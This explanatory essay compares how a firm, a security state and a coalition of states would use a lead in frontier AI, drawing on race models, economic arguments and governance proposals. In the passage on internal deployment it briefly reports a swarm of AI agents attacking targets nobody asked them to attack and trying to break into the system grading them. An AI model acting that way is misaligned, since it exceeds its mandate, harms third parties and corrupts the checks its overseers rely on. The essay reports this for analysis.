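# How a Profit-Seeking Firm, a Security State and a Coalition Would Each Use an AI Lead

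## What an AI lead is, and the three kinds of owner

An AI lead is the margin by which one actor's best AI, released or not, surpasses its nearest rival's. Observers measure it in capability, using test scores, or in time, using the number of months the rival needs to catch up. In 2026 a handful of companies build the most capable systems, called frontier models, which governments see as a source of national power. If one actor pulled far ahead, the effects would depend partly on what that actor wants. A profit-seeking company would use a lead differently from a state that fears its enemies, and a group of countries that built an AI together would first have to agree on who gets what.

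### How large the leads are in December 2026

Public models are the easiest to compare. On 3 December 2026 the strongest, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368 on an index for comparing models over time. The strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this gap in time by finding the first day a public proprietary model reached Kimi's score, which was 93 days earlier. By the same method, Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

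The measured size of a lead depends on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. On one of the non-public tests, which involved moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%.

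So a single figure in months combines several very different gaps. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes talk of an AI race on these grounds, asking which capabilities a lead covers, how large it is and how long it will last. Bauschard adds that people who treat model scores as decisive overlook manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. The objection has some force, and it also applies to ownership, because a firm cares most about the abilities customers pay for, while a security state cares more about hacking and weapons.

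The nearest rival also depends on the owner. Anthropic's is OpenAI or Google, while the US government's is China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong developers in China against three leading American firms. The United States can therefore lead China by several months even when no American firm is far ahead of the others.

These measurements don't cover unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. The real American lead may therefore well exceed 93 days, though Chinese developers may have private models too. Firms own all the models in these comparisons, and no coalition of states owns a frontier model.

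### When a lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2014, setting the high bar of world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and that a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The definition leaves open how the holder would use its lead.

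Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note presented as work in progress, considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any task a human can. If that project then quickly built something far more capable, it might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building a comparable system. The note calls this speculative and says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long that pace lasts, and how far one project can sustain it without outside help.

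A lead of a few months might be enough if AI can do AI research. Suppose two developers each double the efficiency of their software every six months, and one is six months ahead. The leader gets twice as much out of the same computers. Then its AI becomes able to do the research itself, and its doubling time drops to two months. The follower needs six more months to reach that point, and in that time the leader doubles its efficiency three times. The leader is still six months ahead, but its software is now eight times as efficient as the follower's. If the doubling time had dropped to one month, it would be 64 times as efficient.

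The growth rates in this example come from Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, which takes them from earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson. The example leaves out imitation, theft, staff who change employers, and shortages of chips. Sytsma allows for leakage with a simple formula for the yearly rate at which a technology gap feeds on itself:

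λ = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4

Here 1.4 is the yearly growth rate that corresponds to doubling every six months, m is the factor by which automated research speeds up progress, s is the share of software progress that matters for overall technology, and θ is the fraction of the speed-up that rivals fail to copy. With m = 4, s = one half and θ = one quarter, λ is about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5 and uses as the top of a range. At the bottom of the range, −0.30, the effect of imitation is larger than that of the speed-up, so the gap shrinks. Taken alone, a λ of 0.5 doubles the gap (on a logarithmic scale) in about 17 months, and a λ of −0.30 halves it in about 28.

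Sytsma ran thousands of simulations over such ranges, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. Early leads either faded or, even when modest, compounded into extreme economic dominance. Such dominance does not require AI that improves itself, because wide use of AI can yield lessons that improve the next model, and the profits can buy hardware that rivals cannot match. Sytsma assumes throughout that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under its owner's control.

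Experts disagree about both assumptions. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort them into three camps in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to overpower everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who belongs to this camp, thinks it plausible that "mere months" could decide the outcome. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others. The "extinction" camp accepts the fast timetable but expects the owner to lose control of its system. It would then hardly matter who the owner was, so comparing owners makes most sense if they keep control.

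The premise of the six-month example is no longer purely hypothetical. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and sees its unreleased work, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building its successors. The essay does not establish that this process has reached the runaway stage, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden) associates with full automation of AI research.

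### The three owners

A profit-seeking firm wants revenue and a strong position in its market. Investors fund it at first and customers later, and it answers to its board and shareholders within the law of its home country. Some firms also have a public mission. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It still has to raise money as other firms do. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion, and that within days it called for a pause in AI development. Sceptics saw the call as business strategy. It could also have been sincere, and this ambiguity is a recurring problem with firms that profess a mission.

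A security state is a government acting through its military, intelligence and export-control bodies to gain an advantage over rival states. Taxpayers fund it, and it answers to political leaders and, in a democracy, to a legislature and voters, though secrecy limits how much any of them can see. Forethought notes that a state is harder to restrain than a firm. A firm's home government has far more hard power than the firm, can watch what it does and can seize it if it grows too strong. Other countries can only threaten a state, either with war or by withholding the parts needed to make advanced chips.

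A coalition consists of several states, possibly with firms, that own or govern an AI project under agreed shares and rules. Its goals are harder to state because its members want different things, but each wants at least a fair share of the proceeds and some assurance that no other member will take everything. The members fund the project, which is accountable to them through agreed voting rules. They also need a benefit-sharing formula, which sets each member's share of costs, contracts, profits, access or knowledge.

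Forethought sketches one such coalition, a group of democracies whose votes have fixed weights. The votes are weighted because, with one vote per country, people in about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power of a person in the United States. The weights are fixed so that a member can't gain power by increasing its population, which could one day include digital citizens. The arrangement would expire after some years and be open to renegotiation, as happened with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. For Forethought, the main attraction is that the others could resist a member government that turned authoritarian.

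Real owners are mixtures of these three kinds. In 2026 the US government vets some of the models that American firms want to release, so a delayed release may reflect the state's judgement more than the firm's. A defence ministry may depend for its AI on a company that also sells to banks and schools and has its own rules about use. In a coalition, one member may supply most of the chips and talent. Forethought's weighted votes are partly a concession to this, since the United States would be unlikely to join on equal terms. The mixture can also change, and the same note predicts that if a private firm got to AGI first, its government would step in and hastily take over. For each decision a mixed owner makes, it helps to ask who could have made it differently.

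### Four questions to ask of each owner

1. Would it deploy recklessly? It does so if it puts a model to work despite a serious hazard that its own tests or staff have flagged, or skips tests that comparable developers run. An accident alone does not settle the matter, since careful operators have them too.
2. Would it share the gains? An answer has to name what passes to outsiders, which outsiders receive it, and whether the owner can take it back.
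3. Would it keep the lead secret? It does if rivals, regulators or the public remain unaware for a substantial time that the capability exists.
4. Would it hold back for safety? It does if it gives up a training run, a use or a release that it could have carried out and profited from, and safety is the reason. A promise to do so is only a promise.

A developer can reveal what an AI can do without releasing the model for outsiders to use. Mills recounts that an Anthropic mathematician, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude, presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. Anthropic thereby made the capability known but withheld the model. There are also steps between withholding a model and releasing it to the public. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not outsiders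 can use it. Limited release gives a model to selected users but not to the public.

Developers can also be reckless with models they use only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills attributes some of the industry's most alarming incidents to unreleased models, including an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and trying to break into the system that was grading them.

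An owner can share an AI lead in at least three ways. It can share money through taxes, dividends or grants. It can share access by letting others use the model, though it cannot withdraw that access once it publishes the weights. It can also share control, which means a say in what the AI may do and who may use it. An owner may share one of these freely and restrict another. For example, Forethought recommends that countries outside its proposed coalition receive major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, but that authoritarian governments among them get little formal power over the project.

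Holding back is the hardest of the four to recognise from outside. A firm that keeps a model off the market may be cautious, short of chips, or using the model to build the next one, which would widen its lead. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. That would count as holding back where outsiders can confirm that the model was ready, that the delay hurt Anthropic's business and that safety was the motive. Checking a pause across several developers is harder still. In a post quoted by To Vima, Anthropic wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and warned that whoever carried on while others paused could take the lead.

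### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody has yet held a decisive AI lead, so all the evidence on the four questions is indirect. Formal models and economic arguments can show what would follow from given motives, but the modeler has to assume the motives. Companies and governments state their intentions in charters and national strategies, but they wrote these before facing the temptation that comes with a lead. In simulation games, people play the owner for a day, at no risk to themselves. Surveys record whom the public or experts would trust, not who would deserve that trust.

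The closest evidence of how each owner would use a lead is what firms and governments have done with AI up to December 2026. But they had rivals a few months behind them, and a firm that behaves well under that pressure might behave better or worse without it. The public record is also much fuller for firms, whose releases and delays are visible, than for security states, much of whose AI work is classified. Companies and armed forces have both run hazardous machinery for decades, and their record with it fills part of the gap. Coalitions have no record with frontier AI, so the nearest substitutes are the satellites and physics laboratories that countries have built together.

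## Race models: how the size of a lead affects safety effort

A developer that is well ahead can use part of its lead to take precautions, while one with a rival close behind may feel that it can't spare the time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several later models of technology races extend it or address what it leaves out.

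### A race between two teams

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and in a disaster everyone gets 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much worse the team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

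Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's margin D. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below s − D, because it has to make up the whole gap by dropping precautions. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if

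s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

If the leader's safety is at most D/e, the trailing team gains nothing by undercutting it. The leader's payoff is s, so the leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing the race, which is the smaller of 1 and D/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for any number of teams, with D as the gap between the top two.

With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The trailing team is then indifferent, since it expects 0.2 from either overtaking the leader or losing (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the trailing team could win with a safety level of 0.3, which it would prefer to the 0.25 it expects from losing. If e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

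If the leader instead merges with its closest rival, and the next team is twice as far behind as that rival was, then D = 0.4. With e back at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 20%. A merger between two chasing teams could raise the risk by creating a stronger rival.

D is the lead divided by the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety would delay a project by 15 months, a three-month lead gives D = 0.2. If the delay would be only three months, the same lead gives D = 1, and the leader can be completely safe without falling behind, however much its rival wants to win. The model does not estimate how long the delay would be.

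### What this suggests for a firm, a state and a coalition

In the derivation, e is the trailing team's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, so their formulas don't distinguish the leader's from the rival's, but the distinction matters when the teams have different kinds of owners. How much safety a leader can maintain depends on how much its rival dreads the leader's victory, regardless of how the leader feels about the rival.

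All the values here are assumptions, since nobody has measured e or D for any owner. A firm's closest rival is usually another firm, which might survive defeat by selling something else or licensing the winner's technology, so e might be a moderate 0.4. Other firms are also close behind, so D might be 0.1, which makes the leading firm's safety 0.25. A security state's rival may expect to be at the state's mercy if it loses, so e might be 0.9. If the state has a larger lead, with D = 0.3, its safety is 0.33, slightly better than the firm's despite the greater hostility. With D = 0.2, it would be 0.22, slightly worse than the firm's.

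A coalition can improve both D and e. Turning some rivals into members may raise D, and offering outsiders the kind of benefits and guarantees Forethought recommends may lower e. With D = 0.4 and e = 0.6, the coalition's safety is 0.67. But a great power left outside might find an alliance of its enemies more frightening than any one of them. If that raised e to 1, the coalition's safety would fall to 0.4. *The IAEA Solution* models another bargain, in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

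### The number of rivals and what they know

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
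| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the second team in a crowded field tends to be close to the first. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can lower the risk there, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom wins a crowded race. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the two-team race with known capabilities, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

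Surprisingly, a team takes fewer risks when it knows no team's strength, including its own, because it can't tell whether cutting corners would make any difference. Taken at face value, this is an argument for keeping a lead secret.

The original model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Their parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how reliably a higher score wins. A team whose score is 0.2 above its rival's wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the original one.

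Less decisive races are usually safer, since cutting corners on safety gives a smaller advantage. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when the decisiveness parameter, m, was below about 6, and riskier when it was higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have prevented that rush. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, showed the Americans that they were a close second in space, and they sped up. Both cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations and did not test it on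 a wider sample. If automated research makes small AI leads compound, the race may be decisive enough that the argument for secrecy applies again.

### Firms that can watch each other and slow down

In the models so far, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down in response to another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any moment. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and its risk depends on how far the more advanced firm's AI exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses.

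Both firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high they can restrain each other without any government. The trailing firm hurries to close the gap, while the leader goes a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. As a rough illustration, if safety advances half as fast as a racing firm and profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, both do better by keeping pace with safety when racing carries a constant hazard of at least 5% a year. But racing is also stable over a middle range of risks, so two firms can keep racing even though both would gain from slowing down.

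Secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a firm that hides its internal models until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in a companion model, *Racing to Ruin*, that if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes eventual disaster certain. So openness is useful if it lets each firm see that the other has stopped, but dangerous if it only tells a team how close its rival is.

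Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could slow three competing labs between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the racing case from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and fits the strength of competition to match that pace. If a common rule set the share of computing power that every lab spends on making AI more capable, at the level that maximises the labs' joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. Restraint by one lab achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. The useful result is the contrast between racing and a common rule, though its size depends on the scenario's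 inputs.

Gan also finds that if every lab published its findings at once, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead by hurrying. In the original model, a tie is the worst case because the slightest cut in safety wins the race. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

### When a larger lead makes the race more dangerous

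*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a larger lead does not always leave room for more safety, contrary to what the formula D/e implies. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. A laggard with a crude but workable version may risk deploying it, since waiting probably means losing. If it caught up, it could get the same performance at less risk.

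A gap between the leader and the laggard is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a good chance of ending the race. When the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, it gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest. A state with a moderate lead over a hostile and capable rival may therefore be in a worse position than one with a tiny or an enormous lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for states that either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states tend to race when they are nearly level, but with a wider gap the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing.

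An experiment gives these models some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step. An unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the risk of a setback. Players made more unsafe moves after their opponent had made one, and tended to make more when behind than when ahead. However, the effect of position was fragile and came from exploratory analysis, and the study's preregistered predictions about the level of risk and players' attitudes to risk failed. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

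The policy argument for a national lead closely resembles the formula. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", including time for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the United States could lose a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that the race could set off a war, and that humans could lose control of the AI. The race models cover the first and third dangers but leave out war. A lead large enough to leave time for careful work may also be large enough for a nuclear-armed rival to consider attacking before the lead becomes decisive.

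Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the US government would spend its lead on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend. Their doubt exposes a weakness in the formula. D/e is the most safety a leader's position allows, and the leader chooses that much only because the model assumes that it fears disaster and judges the risk correctly. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a counterexample to the idea that a larger lead brings more safety. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, by which time the project's lead was overwhelming.

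Rendall and colleagues do not accept that the superpowers are already in a full race. They see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. Talk of a race could still start one by persuading China that it has to compete. In the model's terms, a state that talks this way can raise its rival's enmity, and so reduce the effort it can itself put into safety without falling behind.

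### What the models leave out

The original model assumes that safety work only slows development. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their version assumes a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and also assumes that states know what their safety research will achieve. But some safety work also makes a system more useful. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* suggested that teams would need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. Where customers reward safety (see the next section), a firm might gain both speed and safety.

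Safety research can also increase the danger. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, where enmity is fairly low, states can refrain from using their most powerful technology as long as each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research lowers that risk to just below 17%, both states always deploy it, and the overall danger rises. Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful about sharing safety research, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

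The models also leave out commercial pressure from customers and legal liability. Gan's labs serve customers, but the revenue does not enter their payoffs. A real firm can lose contracts or lawsuits over a harmful product, so the models probably understate its caution about ordinary failures. They may be more accurate about catastrophes, which customers can't observe in advance and which might make a lawsuit impossible. Customers and liability put much less pressure on a security state.

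The models also treat each owner as a single decision-maker. Emery-Xu and colleagues add some detail by letting regimes differ in how much they fear disaster. They assume that democracies fear it more, and find that a democracy still reduces its safety effort when it faces an autocracy that skimps on safety. But none of the models includes generals, regulators or legislatures who disagree over the choice. This omission matters most for the coalition, whose high score in the comparison above assumes that former rivals act as one team. Real members would keep some enmity towards one another, and any of them might leave and use what it had learned to compete on its own.

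## Economic and political arguments about each owner's incentives

The race models show how much caution a lead allows, but they take the owner's goals as given. Economists and political theorists try to infer those goals from who pays the owner, who can sue it and who can stop it. Any leader has to decide early whether to sell its best AI or keep it for itself.

### Selling the best model or keeping it

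A company that withholds its newest model loses sales. In return, it can use the chips that would have served customers for research, and its rivals can neither use the model nor copy it. The chips cost the same either way, so the company has to weigh revenue against research. Withholding pays when

L × V > R

Here R is the monthly revenue the company gives up, L is the number of months each month of withholding adds to its lead, and V is the later profit from each extra month of lead.

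Suppose a company sells $4 billion of AI a month. This is close to Anthropic's pace in May 2026, which *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) puts at more than $47 billion a year. The other numbers are invented. If the company withholds its newest model and keeps selling the previous one, it loses half its sales, so R is $2 billion. Each month of withholding adds 0.2 months to its lead through faster research and 0.1 months by denying the model to rivals, so L is 0.3. If V is $3 billion, withholding gains the company $0.9 billion and costs it $2 billion, so it sells the newest model. If AI then gets good enough at research to raise L to 1, withholding gains $3 billion, and the company stops selling that model. It switches when a month of withholding adds more than about 20 days to its lead.

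A large lead can cause the same switch without any improvement in research. If rivals are so far behind that the company's previous model is still the best on the market, withholding the new one might cost it only a fifth of its sales. R then falls to $0.8 billion, which is less than the original gain of $0.9 billion, so withholding the model becomes the more profitable choice.

The company also has to pay its bills in the meantime. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of this whether or not it uses the capacity. That 80% averages about $3.5 billion a month. A company with such obligations and only $2 billion a month of remaining sales would be $1.5 billion short each month before it paid staff.

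Investors might cover the shortfall, since they are already counting on profits many years away. Peterson assumes that investors discount future cash at 15% a year and that a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow. OpenAI would then need about $1.3 trillion of annual revenue in ten years to justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, and about three quarters of that value would come from cash received after the tenth year. Under more generous assumptions, the required revenue falls to $347 billion. Investors this patient might accept lower sales now for a bigger lead, but they would have to trust the company's account of a model it wasn't selling.

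Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Those who expected secrecy mentioned rivals and scarce chips. As a reason for release, a startup founder said that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must show growing revenue to do so. The sample is small, and 157 other invited researchers did not take part.

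A company can also earn money from a model it doesn't sell, by using it to trade, discover drugs or write software. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* argues that an edge is worth less when several companies have it, and that a developer selling access must also share the remaining value with its customers. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* describes a similar opportunity in software products, but warns that keeping a model private would probably destroy the revenue from selling access to other developers.

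Using a model internally may be riskier than selling access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outside customers give a model limited access to sensitive data and infrastructure, while its developer may give it full access to both.

A state that owns its AI would lose almost no sales by keeping the model to itself (R is near zero), so even a small addition to its lead is a reason to do so. But its own businesses and hospitals would then go without the best AI, and its allies might resent being excluded. If the state relies on a private developer, it may also have to compensate the developer for lost sales. In the example, that comes to $24 billion a year, which is small compared with a US defence budget of around $1 trillion.

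A coalition's members pay for the project partly to get access to its AI, so a coalition that withheld the AI from them would lose its funding. It has much less reason to share with outsiders.

### Safety that contracts and lawsuits miss

A government that buys AI or regulates its makers has to specify what it wants. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines what happens to the qualities a government can't specify. In its model, the manager of a public service, such as a prison, can put effort into cutting costs, which harms quality, or into improving quality. The contract covers neither kind of change, so the facility's owner decides whether to make it.

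Suppose a cost cut would save $10 million, do $8 million of damage to quality and take $3 million worth of effort. Society would lose $1 million. A private owner makes the cut and gains $7 million, because the public bears the damage. A public manager needs the government's approval, so the two bargain over the $2 million that remains after subtracting the damage from the savings. The manager gets at most $1 million, which is too little to justify the effort.

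A private owner has a stronger incentive to make improvements. Suppose an improvement is worth $10 million and requires $4 million of effort. A private owner can bargain with the government for half the value, $5 million, so it makes the improvement. A public manager whom the government can easily replace might get only $2.5 million, and so would not. Private ownership is therefore always cheaper in this model, but quality may be better or worse.

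Hart and colleagues conclude that private firms should make weapons, because innovation matters a great deal and a government can test whether a weapon performs as promised. They think armed forces should stay public, because a private owner of nuclear weapons could refuse to use them in an emergency until the government paid more. The government can also dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a company to break its contract before removing it.

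Frontier AI has some features that favour private development and others that favour public control. A government can test what a model can do, and it wants rapid innovation. But no contract can fully specify how thoroughly staff should investigate a strange test result, and a company whose AI ran a country's defences could demand almost any price. The argument therefore favours private developers while AI is a product the state can inspect, and public control once the state depends on AI as it depends on an army.

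In their basic model, Hart and colleagues assume that the official in charge acts for the public. When they drop this assumption, they find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, while those who reward public-sector unions privatise too little. They don't consider an arms race, in which a government might reward its own managers for skipping tests. Competition can restrain private cost-cutting, but only where customers can judge quality. They doubt that hospital patients can, and buyers of AI are no better able to notice a rare catastrophic flaw.

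Lawsuits can make a company pay for damage it would otherwise ignore, but they deter too little when the damage exceeds its assets. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $30 billion to remove the risk, although that would leave society $70 billion better off. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay. Liability still works for smaller accidents, where a rich company can afford to compensate the victims.

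States have more money than firms, but the law often protects them from paying damages. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only where it consents. The US government allows many negligence claims, but not those over policy judgements, wartime combat or injuries abroad. When it does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, not from the officials who took the risk. International organisations are usually immune from national courts too, so a coalition's victims might depend on whatever compensation rules its members had written.

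### One Western project or several

If private competition weakens safety, governments could merge the Western developers into one project. Hadshar and Davidson examine this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A merger would end racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson think the benefit may be modest, since regulation could also slow companies that stayed separate. Competition can improve safety, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. A merger's effect on the race with China is unclear. The United States might extend its lead and gain time for a pause by pooling its chips. But China might respond by pooling its own, and an American government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find a pause hard to defend.

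A single Western AI project would concentrate power. No Western competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, and it could keep its best AI to itself without losing customers. It would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Its founders could require it to sell access and submit to oversight, but a government could later drop those requirements, whereas a company with competitors has to sell access to survive.

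A single project would have fewer systems to defend against theft and could get more help from the government. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to be more useful against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

They tentatively conclude that centralising is probably bad overall because it concentrates power. They stress that they could easily be wrong, for instance if only a single project could be made secure or if regulation failed to slow several companies.

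*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) contains the strongest reply, though Bostrom takes no side. If superintelligence might escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause at a critical point while its staff build and test safeguards. The race models suggest it can't do this if it has a close rival. The choice therefore depends largely on how likely a loss of control is. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a chance to pause.

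Hadshar and Davidson also suggest ways to stop one of several companies from pulling too far ahead. A government could make the leader sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Either rule would limit the leader's freedom to keep its AI to itself.

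### The case for a company and the case for a coalition

Bostrom proposes "open global investment", in which one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rival governments. A single country might own up to 20% of a company. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and countries might have to accept rules on responsible AI before their citizens could buy the high-vote shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

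Bostrom gives three reasons for this design. First, property law is older and better tested than any institution governments might invent for AGI. Second, foreign investors would have less reason to sabotage a project they partly owned, and powerful people at home would have a reason to defend it. Third, the plan is close to present practice, so it could start quickly. A company and its government could also restrain each other, because a project would need the support of both.

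Bostrom disputes the usual assumption that public ownership is fairer than private ownership. A project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares such a project with world share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a US national project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake.

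The difference is small, and the comparison doesn't show that the poorest people would gain much under either arrangement. Most of them own no shares, and Bostrom relies on governments, charities and funds to invest for them. The plan would also give founders and early investors a huge windfall, even if they had taken risks with other people's lives. Bostrom concedes that rival powers would probably continue their own projects, because the host government might still block exports of the best AI.

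Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a company is the owner least likely to get far enough ahead to rule the world in practice, because its home government could seize the company first. A coalition may be harder to stop than a single state because it could have more military power, control the whole chip supply chain and face fewer adversaries.

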